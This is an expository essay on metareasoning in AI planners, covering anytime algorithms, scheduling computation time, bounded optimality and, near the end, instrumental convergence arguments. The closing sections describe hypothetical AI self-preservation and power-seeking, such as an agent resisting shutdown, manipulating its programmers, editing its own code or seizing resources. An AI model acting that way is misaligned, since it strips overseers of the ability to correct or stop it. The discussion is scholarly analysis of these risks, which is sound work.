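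A planner that can predict when it will be interrupted can do better. If it expects to be stopped after 60 minutes, it can shift the doubling schedule so that a 30-minute run ends exactly then, and shorter runs of 15 minutes, 7.5 minutes and so on fill the first half hour. If the prediction is right, the factor is two. But if the interruption comes one second early, the longest finished run is 15 minutes and the factor is almost four. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that every schedule with a factor of two for a correct prediction and four in the worst case is this fragile.

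A planner can use a predicted probability distribution over interruption times to choose its schedule. It can always find a schedule that keeps the worst-case factor of four and, if the prediction is correct, has an average factor of at most about 2.77 (4 ln 2). For the distribution that forces the average factor up to 2.77, performance gets worse only gradually as the prediction error grows.

### When another minute is no longer worth it

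If the planner itself chooses when to stop, it needs a performance profile, which gives the expected quality of the answer for each running time. Engineers usually measure it beforehand by running the algorithm on many typical problems and recording the answer's quality at regular intervals.

Suppose the parcel company replays 100 earlier mornings and saves the best route found after each minute. Nobody knows the shortest possible routes, so the engineers let the program run overnight on each morning's parcels and use the result as a reference. They score the first route of the morning as 0 and the overnight route as 100. On average the score is 39 after five minutes, 63 after ten, 86 after twenty and 95 after thirty. A simple curve fits these figures:

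quality after t minutes = 100(1 − e^(−0.1t))

Each minute of search closes nearly a tenth of the remaining gap. The curve holds only for this computer and this kind of delivery round.

Suppose also that each minute of delay costs as much as one point of quality. The planner should continue as long as the next moment of search adds more quality than it costs, and stop when the two are equal. This is the value-of-computation rule applied to a single computation that the planner can extend bit by bit. The slope of the curve is 10e^(−0.1t) points per minute, so the planner stops when

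10e^(−0.1t) = 1, which gives t = 10 ln 10 ≈ 23.0 minutes

The quality is then 90 and the net value about 67.0.

| Minutes of search | Quality | Cost of delay | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 63.2 | 10.0 | 53.2 |
| 20 | 86.5 | 20.0 | 66.5 |
| 23.0 | 90.0 | 23.0 | 67.0 |
| 30 | 95.0 | 30.0 | 65.0 |
| 40 | 98.2 | 40.0 | 58.2 |

The net value hardly changes near the best stopping time, and a planner that stops five minutes too early or too late loses less than two points. So a rough profile is often good enough. The time penalty has a larger effect. If each minute subtracts two points, the planner should stop after 16.1 minutes with a quality of 80, and if each minute subtracts ten or more, it shouldn't search at all.

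The rule works because this curve keeps getting flatter. Many planners find nothing for the first few minutes and then improve quickly. Their slope is zero at the start, so a planner that followed the rule would stop at once, for the same reason that the one-step policy stops too early. Such a planner has to compare the net value at later times with the value of stopping immediately.

### Checking progress at a cost

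A performance profile is an average, and the search goes much better on some runs than on others. Monitoring means checking how good the current answer is while the algorithm runs and revising the stopping time accordingly. With Anytime Repairing A*, the check takes almost no extra computation, because the search can bound how far its current route is from optimal using values it has already computed. With other algorithms, judging the current answer takes time away from improving it.

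A made-up example shows when a planner should check the quality of its answer before deciding whether to keep searching. After ten minutes, the quality is either 50 or 80, with equal odds. Ten more minutes would raise a 50 to 80, but an 80 only to 82. Net value is quality minus one point per minute of search. Without checking, the planner averages a net value of 55 if it stops at ten minutes and 61 if it stops at twenty. If it checks at ten minutes, it continues after a 50, for a net value of 60, and stops after an 80, for 70. The average is 65, so the check is worthwhile if it reduces net value by less than four points. If the quality at ten minutes were always 65, checking would be useless.

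Hansen and Zilberstein (1996) developed a technique for deciding repeatedly during a run whether to stop or continue. It accounts for how much the algorithm's performance varies, how the usefulness of an answer changes with time, how accurately the monitor can judge the current answer, and what monitoring costs. In 2001, they used dynamic programming, working backwards from the latest possible stopping time. The resulting policy specifies, for each time and observed quality, whether the planner should stop, continue without checking the answer, or continue and check it again.

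### Dividing time among several problems

A planner may also have several problems waiting for the same processor. Dean and Boddy used the term "deliberation scheduling" for dividing the processor's time among them. Each problem has an anytime algorithm with a known profile, and a deadline after which more computing on it is useless. *Anytime Problem Solving Using Dynamic Programming*, a paper from the same line of work, calls the general framework "expectation-driven iterative refinement". It constructs an anytime algorithm for the travelling salesman problem, the parcel van's problem of finding the shortest round trip.

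*Allocating Planning Effort when Actions Expire* (Shperberg, Coles and colleagues, 2019) summarises a scheduling algorithm that Boddy and Dean published in 1994. It applies when every profile consists of straight segments that get progressively less steep. The algorithm works backwards from the last deadline, always giving time to the problem that gains most from it among those whose deadline hasn't passed at that point. It then rearranges the allotted time so that the problem with the earliest deadline comes first.

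Suppose one van leaves in 10 minutes and another in 15. Each of the first five minutes spent computing the first van's route saves four minutes of driving, and each minute after that saves two. For the second van, each of the first eight minutes saves three minutes of driving, and each minute after that saves one. Once the first van leaves, the planner can only improve the second van's route, so it spends the last five minutes on that. It allocates the first 10 minutes to whichever route saves more driving per minute. Five go to the first route, saving four minutes each, three go to the second, saving three each, and the remaining two go to the first, saving two each. The planner therefore works on the first route for seven minutes and then on the second for eight, saving 48 minutes of driving.

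A planner that worked forwards and always chose the steepest gain would save only 46. It would spend five minutes on the first van and eight on the second, and by then the first van would have left. A planner that spent all ten minutes before the first departure on the first van would save 45.

Profiles that start flat break this method, and without the flattening condition the scheduling problem is NP-hard.

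### Plans that expire during the search

Deadlines can also depend on the plan. Someone who has to get to the airport can take a bus or a taxi, but the bus plan is only useful if the planner completes it before the bus leaves. Shperberg and colleagues give another example, in which two unfinished plans each need five more minutes of computation and both expire in six. If the planner divided its time equally, it would finish neither, so it should pick one and ignore the other.

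In one model, several candidate plans share one processor. For each plan, the planner has a probability distribution over the computing time still needed to complete it and another over the time at which it expires. The first distribution is a performance profile in which quality is all or nothing, so the expected quality is the probability of having finished. The planner learns a plan's true expiry time only when the plan is complete, because the last action added may depend on, say, a shop's closing time. The planner aims to maximise the probability of completing at least one plan before it expires.

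The model is a Markov decision process whose states record the time on the clock and the computing time each plan has received. The number of states grows exponentially with the number of plans, and the problem is NP-hard even if the planner knows all the expiry times. Shperberg and colleagues therefore propose a greedy rule, which gives the next unit of time to the plan with the highest score:

score = α / (expected expiry time) − log(1 − f) / e

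Here f is the probability of finishing the plan in time if the processor works on it from now for a period e. The second term measures how fast work on this plan reduces the risk of overall failure. The planner fails only if every plan fails. Assuming that failures are independent, the probability of this is the product of the separate failure probabilities, so their logarithms add up. The rule uses the period e for which the rate of reduction is highest, since a plan may need several minutes before it has any chance of being finished. The first term favours plans that expire soon, and the constant α sets how strongly.

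Suppose plan A is equally likely to need two or five more minutes, and it expires in two minutes. Plan B has a ¾ chance of needing two more minutes and otherwise needs twenty, and it expires in four minutes. Working on A first and then on B succeeds 87.5 per cent of the time. Starting with B succeeds 75 per cent of the time, because A will have expired. With logarithms to base 2, the second term is 0.5 for A and 1 for B, so the planner wrongly starts with B if α is zero. If α is 10, A scores 5.5 and B scores 3.5, so the planner starts with A.

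Shperberg and colleagues tested the rule on four kinds of distribution with between 2 and 100 candidate plans, running each setting 500 times. One kind came from a real planner working on tasks from a competition for factory robots. To measure the profiles, they ran A* from each point in saved search trees and counted the expansions needed to reach the goal. They grouped points that looked equally promising and used the distribution of counts in each group as the profile.

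The greedy rule succeeded in 77 per cent of runs on average. A version of Boddy and Dean's backward scheduling succeeded in 60 per cent, but it was nearly as good as the greedy rule when the expiry times were known (78 per cent, against 82 for the greedy rule). Always working on the plan with the best chance succeeded in 52 per cent of runs, choosing plans at random in 38 per cent, and dividing time equally among them in 36 per cent. Exact solutions were feasible only for some of the cases with two plans, and in those cases the greedy rule came within three to seven percentage points of them.

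The best results came with α set to zero, which removes the urgency term. It helps explain this that f already counts a plan that would finish too late as a failure. The term may also have been a poor measure of urgency, and the same group later found a flaw in it. If plan B in the example instead expired after two minutes with probability ¾ and after ten otherwise, the average would still be four minutes, so the scores would stay the same and a planner with α at 10 would still start with A. But B usually couldn't wait any more. Starting with A would now succeed about 59 per cent of the time, while starting with B would still succeed 75 per cent.

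In *Situated Temporal Planning Using Deadline-aware Metareasoning*, Shperberg, Coles and colleagues replace the urgency term with the damage a delay would do. In its simplest form, the new score is the rate of progress if the planner works on the plan now, minus the rate if it starts later. In the original example, a two-minute delay leaves A with no chance but doesn't harm B, so A scores 0.5 and B scores 0. In the changed example, B scores 0.85, and the planner correctly starts with B.

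These tests and examples give the planner its probability distributions. A working planner has to estimate them during the search, and quickly, because it may have thousands of partial plans. In *Beyond Cost-to-go Estimates in Situated Temporal Planning*, Coles, Shperberg and colleagues built a cruder rule into a real planner. The rule uses only the average search time and expiry time of each partial plan, and it favours plans with a lot of time to spare relative to the search they still need. On 42 of the factory-robot tasks, the planner finished in time on 27 to 30 with this rule, depending on α, and on 21 with a standard search order. Even a large negative α, which favours the plans that expire last, solved 27, so most of the improvement probably came from the spare-time term. The standard order also solved one task that the new rule did not.

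### Acting before the plan is complete

Sometimes there isn't enough time to finish any plan before acting. *Metareasoning for Interleaved Planning and Execution* (Elboher, Shperberg and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that has to reach an airport terminal within 30 minutes. A train leaves in six minutes and takes 22. It stops at the right terminal with probability 0.8, and otherwise the agent will be late. A taxi takes 20 minutes, and paying the driver takes either one minute or ten, with equal odds. Both options start with a two-minute lift ride, and the taxi also requires a two-minute phone call before the ride. The planner needs seven more minutes to complete the train plan, by which time the train will have left. The taxi plan needs either one more minute or eight.

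If the agent had to finish planning before it moved, only the taxi could work, and only if both the planning and the payment were quick, which has a probability of 25 per cent. The best policy is to work on the taxi plan for one minute. If that produces a plan with a quick payment, the agent calls the taxi. Otherwise it gets into the lift, boards the train and keeps working on the train plan along the way. This succeeds with probability 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.8, or 85 per cent. *A Formal Metareasoning Model of Concurrent Planning and Execution* (2023) describes a variant of the example in which dividing the planning time equally between train and taxi always fails.

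Acting early gives a planner more time to search but rules out every plan that begins differently. A bad action may make the goal unreachable, which is worse than wasting a little search on the wrong computation. *Planning and Acting While the Clock Ticks* (Coles, Karpas and colleagues, 2024) therefore describes a cautious planner that estimates its chance of success if it takes an action now and if it waits. It acts only if acting now improves that chance by more than a threshold and it has already explored a minimum number of states beyond that action.

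Coles and colleagues tested this on the factory-robot tasks with simulated processors of different speeds. On slow processors, the planner that could act early solved many more problems than the one that couldn't, and the difference shrank as the processor got faster. They note that an infinitely fast planner would do best to finish its plan before acting. They expect the method to be useful for robotic space explorers, whose processors are at least ten times slower than those on Earth. Acting early made no real difference on a set of office delivery tasks, because nearly every version of the planner solved nearly every task.

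The planners described so far stop at the first plan they find that is still in time. In *Situated Planning with Soft Goals* (Coles, Karpas and colleagues, 2026), the planner may keep looking for a better one, and any plan it already has changes which risks are worth taking. Suppose failing to find any plan costs 100 and there is time to explore only one of two options. The safe option will certainly produce a plan with a cost of 15. The risky option will produce a plan with a cost of 5 half the time and nothing otherwise, so its expected cost is 52.5 and the planner should choose the safe one. If the planner already has a plan with a cost of 20 that it can still use afterwards, the expected cost of the risky option falls to 12.5, and it becomes the better choice. Of six test problems that Coles and colleagues report, chosen from those where the results differed, their planner left fewer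 goals unachieved than the older planner on five and more on one.

### A curve and a clock

Each of these planners has a small computation model, which consists of a clock and one or more curves that relate computing time to results. The interruption comes from outside the planner. In contract scheduling, it is represented by a single number, the time at which somebody stops the program, and predicting the interruption means estimating that time. The planner can arrange its runs around the interruption but, as in the decision process of Hay and colleagues, can't postpone it.

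When planners act while they think, their actions affect their search, but in the model of Elboher and colleagues they do so only by taking time and by ruling out plans that begin differently. No action changes the curves themselves, so these planners may be less close to having a self-model than they seem. The set-up of Lin and colleagues has much the same limit. In the 2024 tests by Coles and colleagues, the experimenters set the processor's speed, and nothing the simulated robots did could alter it.

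Elboher and colleagues mention an agent that must solve a puzzle in a room before the closing walls crush it. Their model treats the moment when the walls meet like the departure of a train, as a time after which no plan counts as a success. A designer could enter a later deadline for plans that begin by jamming the walls, and the planner might then choose one of those. The model does not represent the fact that the planner itself is in the room, so the planner would choose such a plan for the same reason that it might prefer a later train.

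## The limits of optimal reasoning about computation

The parcel planner found its best stopping time by setting the slope of a curve equal to the cost of delay, which takes a computer almost no time. Other metalevel calculations, such as working out a policy for every possible time and observed quality, take much longer. If the van has to wait for such a calculation, the planner should first decide whether the calculation is worth the delay. But making that decision also takes computation, and so does deciding how to make it. The regress objection to rational metareasoning is that a planner that had to justify every computation before running it would never start.

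### Deciding how to decide

*Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality* (Thorstad, 2022) describes the regress as a ladder of decision problems. Suppose you are choosing how much to save for retirement this year. In the basic problem, D0, your options are sums of money. But you could also think before choosing, and adding the ways of thinking to your options gives a larger problem, D1. Adding ways of deciding how to think gives D2, and so on. Each problem seems to describe your situation more completely than the last, so it is unclear which one you should solve.

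In daily life, people at some point stop deliberating about how to deliberate, and the philosopher Hanti Lin (2014) takes the problem to be explaining what makes it rational to stop. Barton Lipman and others have treated the infinite regress as a single problem, the limit of the smaller ones, and looked for the best option in it. Thorstad doubts that people with limited minds face such a problem. Jon Elster proposed that at some level one should stop deliberating and take an option that is good enough. Thorstad objects that this requires a threshold for "good enough" and an order in which to look at the options, and one can deliberate about both, so the regress continues.

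Thorstad's own solution is to judge each level separately. An action is rational if it is the best one available, and a way of deliberating is rational if it is the best one available given the time and effort it takes. A dispatcher who uses a sensible quick rule may therefore deliberate rationally and still sometimes choose an irrational route. Nobody has to solve all the levels together, and at the higher ones the rational choice may be to do nothing, because the benefit of more thinking there wouldn't justify the time and effort. This explains how stopping can be rational, but it doesn't help a designer decide where to stop.

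Designers usually stop after one simple metalevel. The planner estimates the value of its computations with a quick rule, such as the one-step policy, and does not reason about the rule itself. It sometimes chooses badly, but it spends little time choosing. The designer can also compile the metalevel policy by doing the long calculations before the planner is in use, when there is more time. Hay and colleagues did this with the blinkered policy, so their program only had to look up values in a table. Compiling requires knowing in advance what kinds of problem the planner will face. A more radical approach is to stop requiring the planner to optimise its own thinking, and to look for the best program instead.

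### How much of the budget to spend on metareasoning

Some metareasoning problems are simple enough to solve with a formula. In *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning* (1990), Horvitz and Breese asked how a program should divide its time between choosing or improving a method and running it. They divided the total time into metareasoning, execution and a constant for working out the division. The constant ends the regress of reasoning about reasoning, because the program knows beforehand how long that last step will take.

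Suppose a calculation would take 60 seconds, but the program can first look for a faster way to organise it. After m seconds of looking, the calculation takes 60e^(−0.1m) seconds. Leaving out the constant, the total is

m + 60e^(−0.1m)

The total time is smallest when the program spends m = 10 ln 6 seconds, or about 17.9 seconds, on metareasoning. The calculation then takes 10 seconds, so the program finishes in 27.9 seconds instead of 60. If the original calculation took ten minutes, the program should spend 41 of its 51 seconds on metareasoning. If it took ten seconds or less, the program should start calculating at once, because even the first second of metareasoning would shorten the calculation by less than a second.

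In *Ideal Reformulation of Belief Networks* (1990), Breese and Horvitz applied this idea to probability networks like the one in the intensive-care example. A program can group a network's variables in different ways before solving it, and some groupings make it much faster to solve. Their program repeatedly compared the value of looking for a better grouping with the value of solving the network using the best one so far. They found that the benefit of optimising how time is divided between searching and solving depends heavily on how delay affects the value of the answer. For example, if any answer within a minute were equally good, a program that could easily finish in that time would gain nothing from dividing its time better.

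### Metareasoning problems that are hard to solve

Conitzer and Sandholm, in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* (2003), proved that some basic forms of metareasoning are computationally hard. One is dividing computing time among several problems. In their example, a newspaper company receives the next day's orders by midnight and must route its trucks in three cities by 5 a.m. Each city has default routes that an anytime algorithm can improve, and the company knows exactly how much any amount of computing time would save in each city.

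With five hours, the largest possible saving is 2.5, for example from spending three hours on the first city and two on the second. If the trucks could wait until 6 a.m., the largest saving would be 4, from spending all six hours on the third city. So adding an hour to the best five-hour plan does not give the best six-hour plan. The sixth hour on the third city must add at least 1.5 to the saving, because no use of five hours saves more than 2.5.

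A greedy planner gives each hour to the city where that hour saves most. This works when every performance profile gets steadily flatter, because each city's best hours then come first. But when a large gain comes after several poor hours, a greedy planner may never reach it. Conitzer and Sandholm point out that such profiles are common. Some planners find nothing at first, and some algorithms improve a route by exchanging two links at a time until no exchange helps, then start improving it again when they switch to exchanging three.

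The general problem is NP-complete, meaning it is NP-hard and a proposed division of time is easy to check. The proof uses the knapsack problem, which asks whether some selection of items under a weight limit is worth at least a given amount. For each item, Conitzer and Sandholm construct a profile that stays flat for as many steps as the item weighs, then rises by one point per step until it reaches the item's value. Choosing which profiles to start on is equivalent to choosing which items to pack. They note that this proves only weak NP-completeness, so methods that are fast when the number of time steps is modest may still exist. The newspaper company could simply compare the 28 ways of dividing six whole hours among three cities.

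Uncertainty about what a computation will return also makes metareasoning hard. Conitzer and Sandholm describe a robot that can dig at one of three sites, where it may find gold (worth 5), silver (3) or copper (2). Finding nothing is worth 0, and not digging is worth 1. The prior probability is 1/8 for gold and 1/2 each for silver and copper. Testing for gold or copper takes two units of time, and testing for silver takes three.

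With five units, the robot should test for silver first. If it finds silver, it should use the remaining time to test for gold, since copper would be worth less. Otherwise, it should test for copper. The same model applies to a planner whose tests are computations. Even choosing the first test is NP-hard in general, and it is still NP-hard when each option allows at most one test with two possible results and all the final values are −1, 0 or 1.

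In the hardest of the problems, the robot has to find out whether a gap in the floor is a staircase, a hole or a canyon, which are equally likely. Going down a staircase is worth 2, jumping over a hole is worth 1, and walking away is worth 0. A wrong guess destroys the robot, so it must walk away unless it is certain. It can check whether it is indoors, drop something and listen for it to land, or see whether it can walk around the gap.

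If the robot has time for one test, it should check whether it is indoors, because only a staircase is consistent with a "yes". Dropping something is never enough on its own, since either result is consistent with a hole. But if the robot has time for two tests, it should start by dropping something and choose the second test based on the result. This has an expected utility of 5/12, while starting with either of the other tests gives at most 1/3.

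Conitzer and Sandholm prove that this problem is PSPACE-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. Researchers generally believe that some of these problems are harder than any NP-complete problem. If the situation fully determines the result of each test, the problem is still NP-hard. Conitzer and Sandholm conclude that the exact policies decision theory recommends are not always feasible, but they don't regard this as an argument against metareasoning. They suggest developing approximations, fast methods for special cases, and even "meta-metareasoning" algorithms.

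### Why metareasoning can also be only polynomially harder

Lin and colleagues proved a theorem in 2015 that sounds much more encouraging: optimal metareasoning for Markov decision processes is at most polynomially harder than solving the original planning problem. In their model, the planner has one fixed algorithm for solving the problem. At each step it either runs one more instruction of the algorithm or takes the action the algorithm currently recommends.

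The proof gives a procedure for finding the best policy. The procedure runs the algorithm to the end and records every configuration it passes through. It then combines each configuration with each state of the world and solves the resulting Markov decision process, in time polynomial in the size of that process. With a thousand world states and an algorithm that runs for a million steps, the process would have a billion states.

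This is consistent with the hardness results because the two papers measure difficulty against different things. Lin and colleagues compare the time metareasoning takes with the running time of the planner's algorithm. If that algorithm takes exponential time, the metareasoning may too. Conitzer and Sandholm compare the time metareasoning takes with the length of the problem's description, which can be very short. A description of twenty options with one yes-or-no test each fits on a page, but each option can be untested, positive or negative, which gives about 3.5 billion possible states of knowledge. Listing every state in a Markov decision process would make the description enormous before any metareasoning began.

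Lin and colleagues' planner also has a simpler choice than the newspaper company and the robots, which must choose among many possible computations. The planner decides only whether to think. Its algorithm determines what it thinks about, and because the algorithm is deterministic, its configurations form a single sequence.

Lin and colleagues call optimal metareasoning "utterly impractical". It takes appreciably more computation than solving the original problem, so the planner would have to decide how to divide its time between the two, which starts the regress again. The procedure in the proof may also solve the planning problem completely before metareasoning begins, leaving nothing to decide. The theorem also assumes advance knowledge of how the planner's algorithm will proceed. Lin and colleagues therefore use a one-step rule whose running time at each state grows linearly with the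 number of actions.

### Bounded optimality

Russell and Subramanian argue in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995) that the trouble comes from seeking the wrong kind of optimum, and they propose looking for the best program instead of the best action or sequence of computations. Perfect rationality requires the best action at every moment, which no real machine can compute in time. A program with what they call calculative rationality eventually finds the action that would have been best when it started, but in chess this might take 10⁵⁰ times too long. Metalevel rationality requires the best sequence of computations for each decision, and finding that sequence is often harder than making the decision itself.

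Their definition has four parts. The environment E has a state, which the agent's actions change, and it sends the agent percepts, such as camera images. The machine M runs a program one step at a time. At each step it takes the latest percept and the contents of the program's memory, and returns new contents and an action, which may be to do nothing while the program is still thinking. L is the set of all programs that M can run. A utility function U rates complete histories of the environment. V(l, M, E) is then the utility of the history that results when program l runs on M in E. If the designer is unsure which environment the agent will face, V is an average weighted by probability. A program is bounded-optimal if

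V(l, M, E) ≥ V(l′, M, E) for every program l′ in L

A computer with a fixed amount of memory can hold only finitely many programs, so at least one of them satisfies this condition. The regress disappears because the definition doesn't require a program to justify its computations. If a program spends time on metareasoning, or on reasoning about its metareasoning, that time affects V like any other delay. As Hüllermeier and colleagues point out, metareasoning prescribes an architecture with separate levels, while bounded optimality is a standard for whole programs. A bounded optimal program may have several levels or none.

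Russell and Subramanian find the best program only for a small class of machines that run a fixed sequence of decision rules. Each rule takes a known time and recommends an action of known expected quality. When a deadline arrives, the machine takes the action recommended by the best rule it has completed. If the deadline is known in advance, the best program is the single highest-quality rule that can finish in time.

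If the deadline is uncertain, running a sequence of rules can be better. Suppose rule A takes two seconds and has a quality of 0.2, rule B takes five seconds and has a quality of 0.5, and rule C takes seven seconds and has a quality of 0.7. The deadline is equally likely to come at any moment in the next ten seconds. If the machine runs A and then B, it has A's answer after two seconds and B's after seven. The expected quality is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.25. No other sequence does better, although B alone does equally well. C alone has an expected quality of only 0.21, even though its answer is the best of the three.

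For larger sets of rules, Russell and Subramanian found the best sequence by dynamic programming, filling in a table with the highest value of any sequence that ends with a given rule at a given time. They tested this on a simulated mail sorter, in which a neural network reads the postcode on each letter and the next letter arrives after a random interval. If no network has finished by then, the letter goes into the reject bin. The 40 available networks took from 1 to 40 seconds to run, and the slower ones were more accurate. At the most productive arrival rate, six letters a minute, the best sequence achieved about 7 per cent more utility than the best single network without more computing power.

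### Optimal up to a faster machine

Even a small change to the machine may change which program is the best, and the exact optimum is probably very hard to find for more complex agents. Russell and Subramanian therefore define a weaker property, asymptotic bounded optimality. Let n measure the complexity of an environment, let V* be a program's lowest value in any environment of complexity n, and let kM be a machine k times as fast as M. A program l has the property if there are constants k and n₀ such that

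V*(l, kM, n) ≥ V*(l′, M, n) for every program l′ and every n > n₀

A fixed increase in speed is enough for l to match any rival in all sufficiently complex environments. Computer scientists usually compare algorithms in a similar way, ignoring constant factors in running time.

The weaker property allows one program to serve for many deadlines. The construction uses the doubling schedule for contract algorithms and has the same factor of four. The universal program runs the best program for a one-second deadline, then for two seconds, four seconds, eight seconds and so on. With the three rules above, it runs nothing, then A, then A again, then C. On a machine four times as fast, A's answer is ready after half a second and C's after 2.75 seconds. On the original machine, running A and then B gives answers after two and seven seconds, so the universal program is never behind, whenever the deadline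 comes.

The universal program also needs a stopping rule if no deadline interrupts it. Russell and Subramanian have the designer set an "aspiration level", the quality at which the program stops and acts. This is like Simon's satisficing, except that the designer calculates the threshold from how delay reduces utility.

### Using time well without a computation model

The finished mail sorter runs a list of networks in order from least to most accurate and uses the answer from the last one to finish. The designer's algorithm needed the networks' running times and accuracies and the distribution of arrival times, but the sorter needs almost none of this information. It does not have to estimate how long the next network will take or how much it will help.

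A program can use its time as well as any other in its class without having a computation model, let alone a self-model, because the designer did the optimising. Russell and Subramanian make a similar point about goals: some agents may represent the utility function U explicitly, but the definition doesn't require it, because U is part of the designer's problem. Good timing is therefore weak evidence about what a program represents. Bounded optimality also allows for computation models, and a program that faces very varied problems may do best with one.

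Learning can replace part of the designer's work. Russell and Subramanian consider a separate learning algorithm that finds the rules and estimates their quality from experience. If each learned rule is within ε of the best rule with the same running time, and each quality estimate is within δ of the truth, the resulting program falls short of the bounded-optimal one by at most ε + 2δ. The agent need not represent any of this learning, because it happens outside the agent. The same could be true of a neural network whose training penalises long computations.

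They leave open what happens when the agent learns. If its program is too small to store everything it needs, there may be no stable best version, and the agent may have to rewrite itself as conditions change. But its machine, M, stays fixed, so even this agent could not act on M, as in the earlier models.

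## What instrumental convergence arguments assume about a self-model

If agents could act on the machines that run them, the thesis of instrumental convergence implies that agents with many different goals would protect those machines and acquire better ones. Some arguments for the thesis require the agent to have a self-model, while others require only that its model include a situation in which its choices no longer make a difference. Training might produce this behaviour even in a system that models neither itself nor such a situation.

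### Agents that know they run on code

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that almost all advanced AI systems would try to understand and improve themselves. Omohundro called this a drive, meaning a tendency that a system has unless somebody deliberately counteracts it. The argument begins with a system that chooses actions by their expected effect on its goals. If it can change its own program, some changes will help it achieve more, but others would be disastrous by its present standards. A change could stop it working, or garble its description of its goals so that it works towards something else. The system therefore has a reason to study its own operation carefully before it changes anything.

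Omohundro argues that self-modelling results from pursuing goals. But a system can only start modelling itself if it already represents that it has a program, that it can change the program, and that its later success depends on the program. The parcel planner's table of running times contains none of these facts, so the argument gives the planner no reason to learn more about itself.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, named the instrumental convergence thesis and combined it with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. Bostrom's argument for self-preservation, which doesn't mention programs, assumes that the agent has a goal that extends into the future and can make success more likely if it still exists then. Such an agent has a reason to keep existing even if it doesn't value its own existence.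 It still has to recognise this reason, and Bostrom thinks more intelligent agents are more likely to do so.

Bostrom points out that software can move between machines and make exact copies of itself, so keeping its goals intact is in a sense more fundamental than keeping any one copy running. If the parcel company had an identical planner on a second server, the first could lose power at noon without delaying any parcels. An agent that took this into account would need to represent which programs share its goals, and might place little value on its own hardware.

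Bostrom also recognizes that thinking uses resources. If intelligence requires time, effort or storage, an agent may prefer to have less of it. The larva of the sea squirt, for example, swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain.

The downside of further thinking also limits one of Bostrom's examples. An agent that only has to make 32 paperclips might use unlimited resources to check repeatedly that it has made 32 good ones. Bostrom says that this happens only if checking has no relevant downside. Suppose success has a utility of 1, there is a 1 per cent chance of a mistake, and each test makes the remaining chance ten times smaller. The first test adds 0.009 to expected utility, the second 0.0009 and the third 0.00009. If running a test reduces utility by 0.0001, a rational planner stops after two. If that reduction becomes a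 thousand times smaller, it stops after five.

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, tried to make the argument without relying on the idea of a utility-maximising agent. Carlsmith considers systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, business strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans using models of the world. They also have "strategic awareness", meaning that these models represent with reasonable accuracy what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people and the environment.

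Carlsmith then argues that people will have strong incentives to build such systems, and that it will be much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than systems that only look attractive to deploy. Some deployed systems would then seek power, on a scale that might permanently disempower humanity. In 2021 Carlsmith estimated the probability of such a catastrophe by 2070 at about 5 per cent, and a year later raised the estimate to more than 10 per cent.

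Strategic awareness is mostly knowledge of the world. A dispatch program might know that whoever holds the depot keys decides which vans leave, and that if it held them, the drivers would follow its routes and more of its parcels would arrive. It has to connect the keys with its own instructions, but it doesn't need to know that it is a program or where its server is. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) uses a different condition, situational awareness, which is much closer to a self-model because the system must know that it is an AI system and whether it is in training or in use.

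*Convergent strategies of self-modification*, from the online AI alignment reference Arbital, gives the most explicit condition. It describes an agent that understands that it has code and that this code matters to its goals. If the agent wants only paperclips and finds a shutdown procedure in its code, it will by default prefer that the procedure never runs, because shutting down would mean fewer paperclips. An agent that can't edit its code directly might use a robot to operate the programmers' console, manipulate the programmers into making the change, or build a second agent with the code it prefers.

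Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* similarly argues that an agent won't automatically see more computing power as useful unless it understands "I am a cognitive program" and knows that it achieves more of its goals when it has more resources to run on. This looks right for an agent that reasons its way to seeking computing power.

### Taking resources without representing oneself

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models part of Omohundro's argument mathematically. The model universe consists of separate regions, each with its own state. The agent acts in every region at each step, but some actions require certain resources, and some produce new resources. The agent's utility is the sum of the values it places on each region's final state, and it follows the strategy with the highest utility.

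Suppose an agent values every final state of one region equally, can extract resources from that region without lasting loss, and can use them to get a better result elsewhere than it could without them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that every optimal strategy then takes resources from the region. The result still holds if the agent cares somewhat about the region, as long as the gain elsewhere is larger than the most it could lose there.

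The paper illustrates this with a universe made of bits. The agent can burn a bit, which destroys it and yields one unit of energy, or spend one unit to turn a 0 into a 1. Suppose region A contains 0000, region B contains 1010, and the agent values only the number of ones in A. If it leaves B alone, it can get a utility of at most 2, by burning two bits of A and using the energy to flip the other two. If it burns all four bits of B, it can flip every bit of A and get 4. Anyone who lived in B and liked its pattern would lose it. An agent that also valued ones in B would still change the region, by burning its zeros or turning them into ones.

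The agent in this model is not located in any region. The model represents which resources the agent holds and what it can do with them, but not a body, a program or a computer. Benson-Tilsen and Soares find this unsatisfactory because it gives the agent a special status in the laws of physics. To represent the agent's death, they would have to stipulate that its actions have no effect once some region enters a certain state. To represent computing power, they could let the agent act only once every hundred turns, and more often if it acquires certain resources. They call both devices "somewhat ad hoc".

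### A choice between "off" and three other endings

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proved more general results for Markov decision processes. In a simple example, an agent must first choose between switching itself off and staying on. Switching off is a permanent end state, and staying on lets the agent choose among three other permanent end states. Nobody knows the agent's goal, so we can model the values of the four end states as independent random draws from the same continuous distribution.

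Each end state is then equally likely to be the best. The agent reaches one of them by switching off and the other three by staying on, so staying on is best with probability 3/4. If the agent could reach n end states by staying on, the probability would be n/(n + 1).

The agent's later choice produces this result, and survival alone would not. If the agent stayed on and one of the three endings were picked at random, it would be comparing the average of three random values with a single random value. For a symmetric distribution, such as the uniform distribution between 0 and 1, each option would be better half the time.

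The size of the advantage also matters. If values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the agent can expect 1/2 from being off and 3/4 from the best of the three other endings. If staying on has a cost c, the probability that it is still the better choice is

3/4 − c + c⁴/4

The probability that an agent with an unknown goal will avoid shutdown falls from about 65 per cent when doing so has a cost of 0.1 to 50 per cent at 0.25 and 27 per cent at 0.5.

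Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to achieve goals from there:

power of s = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

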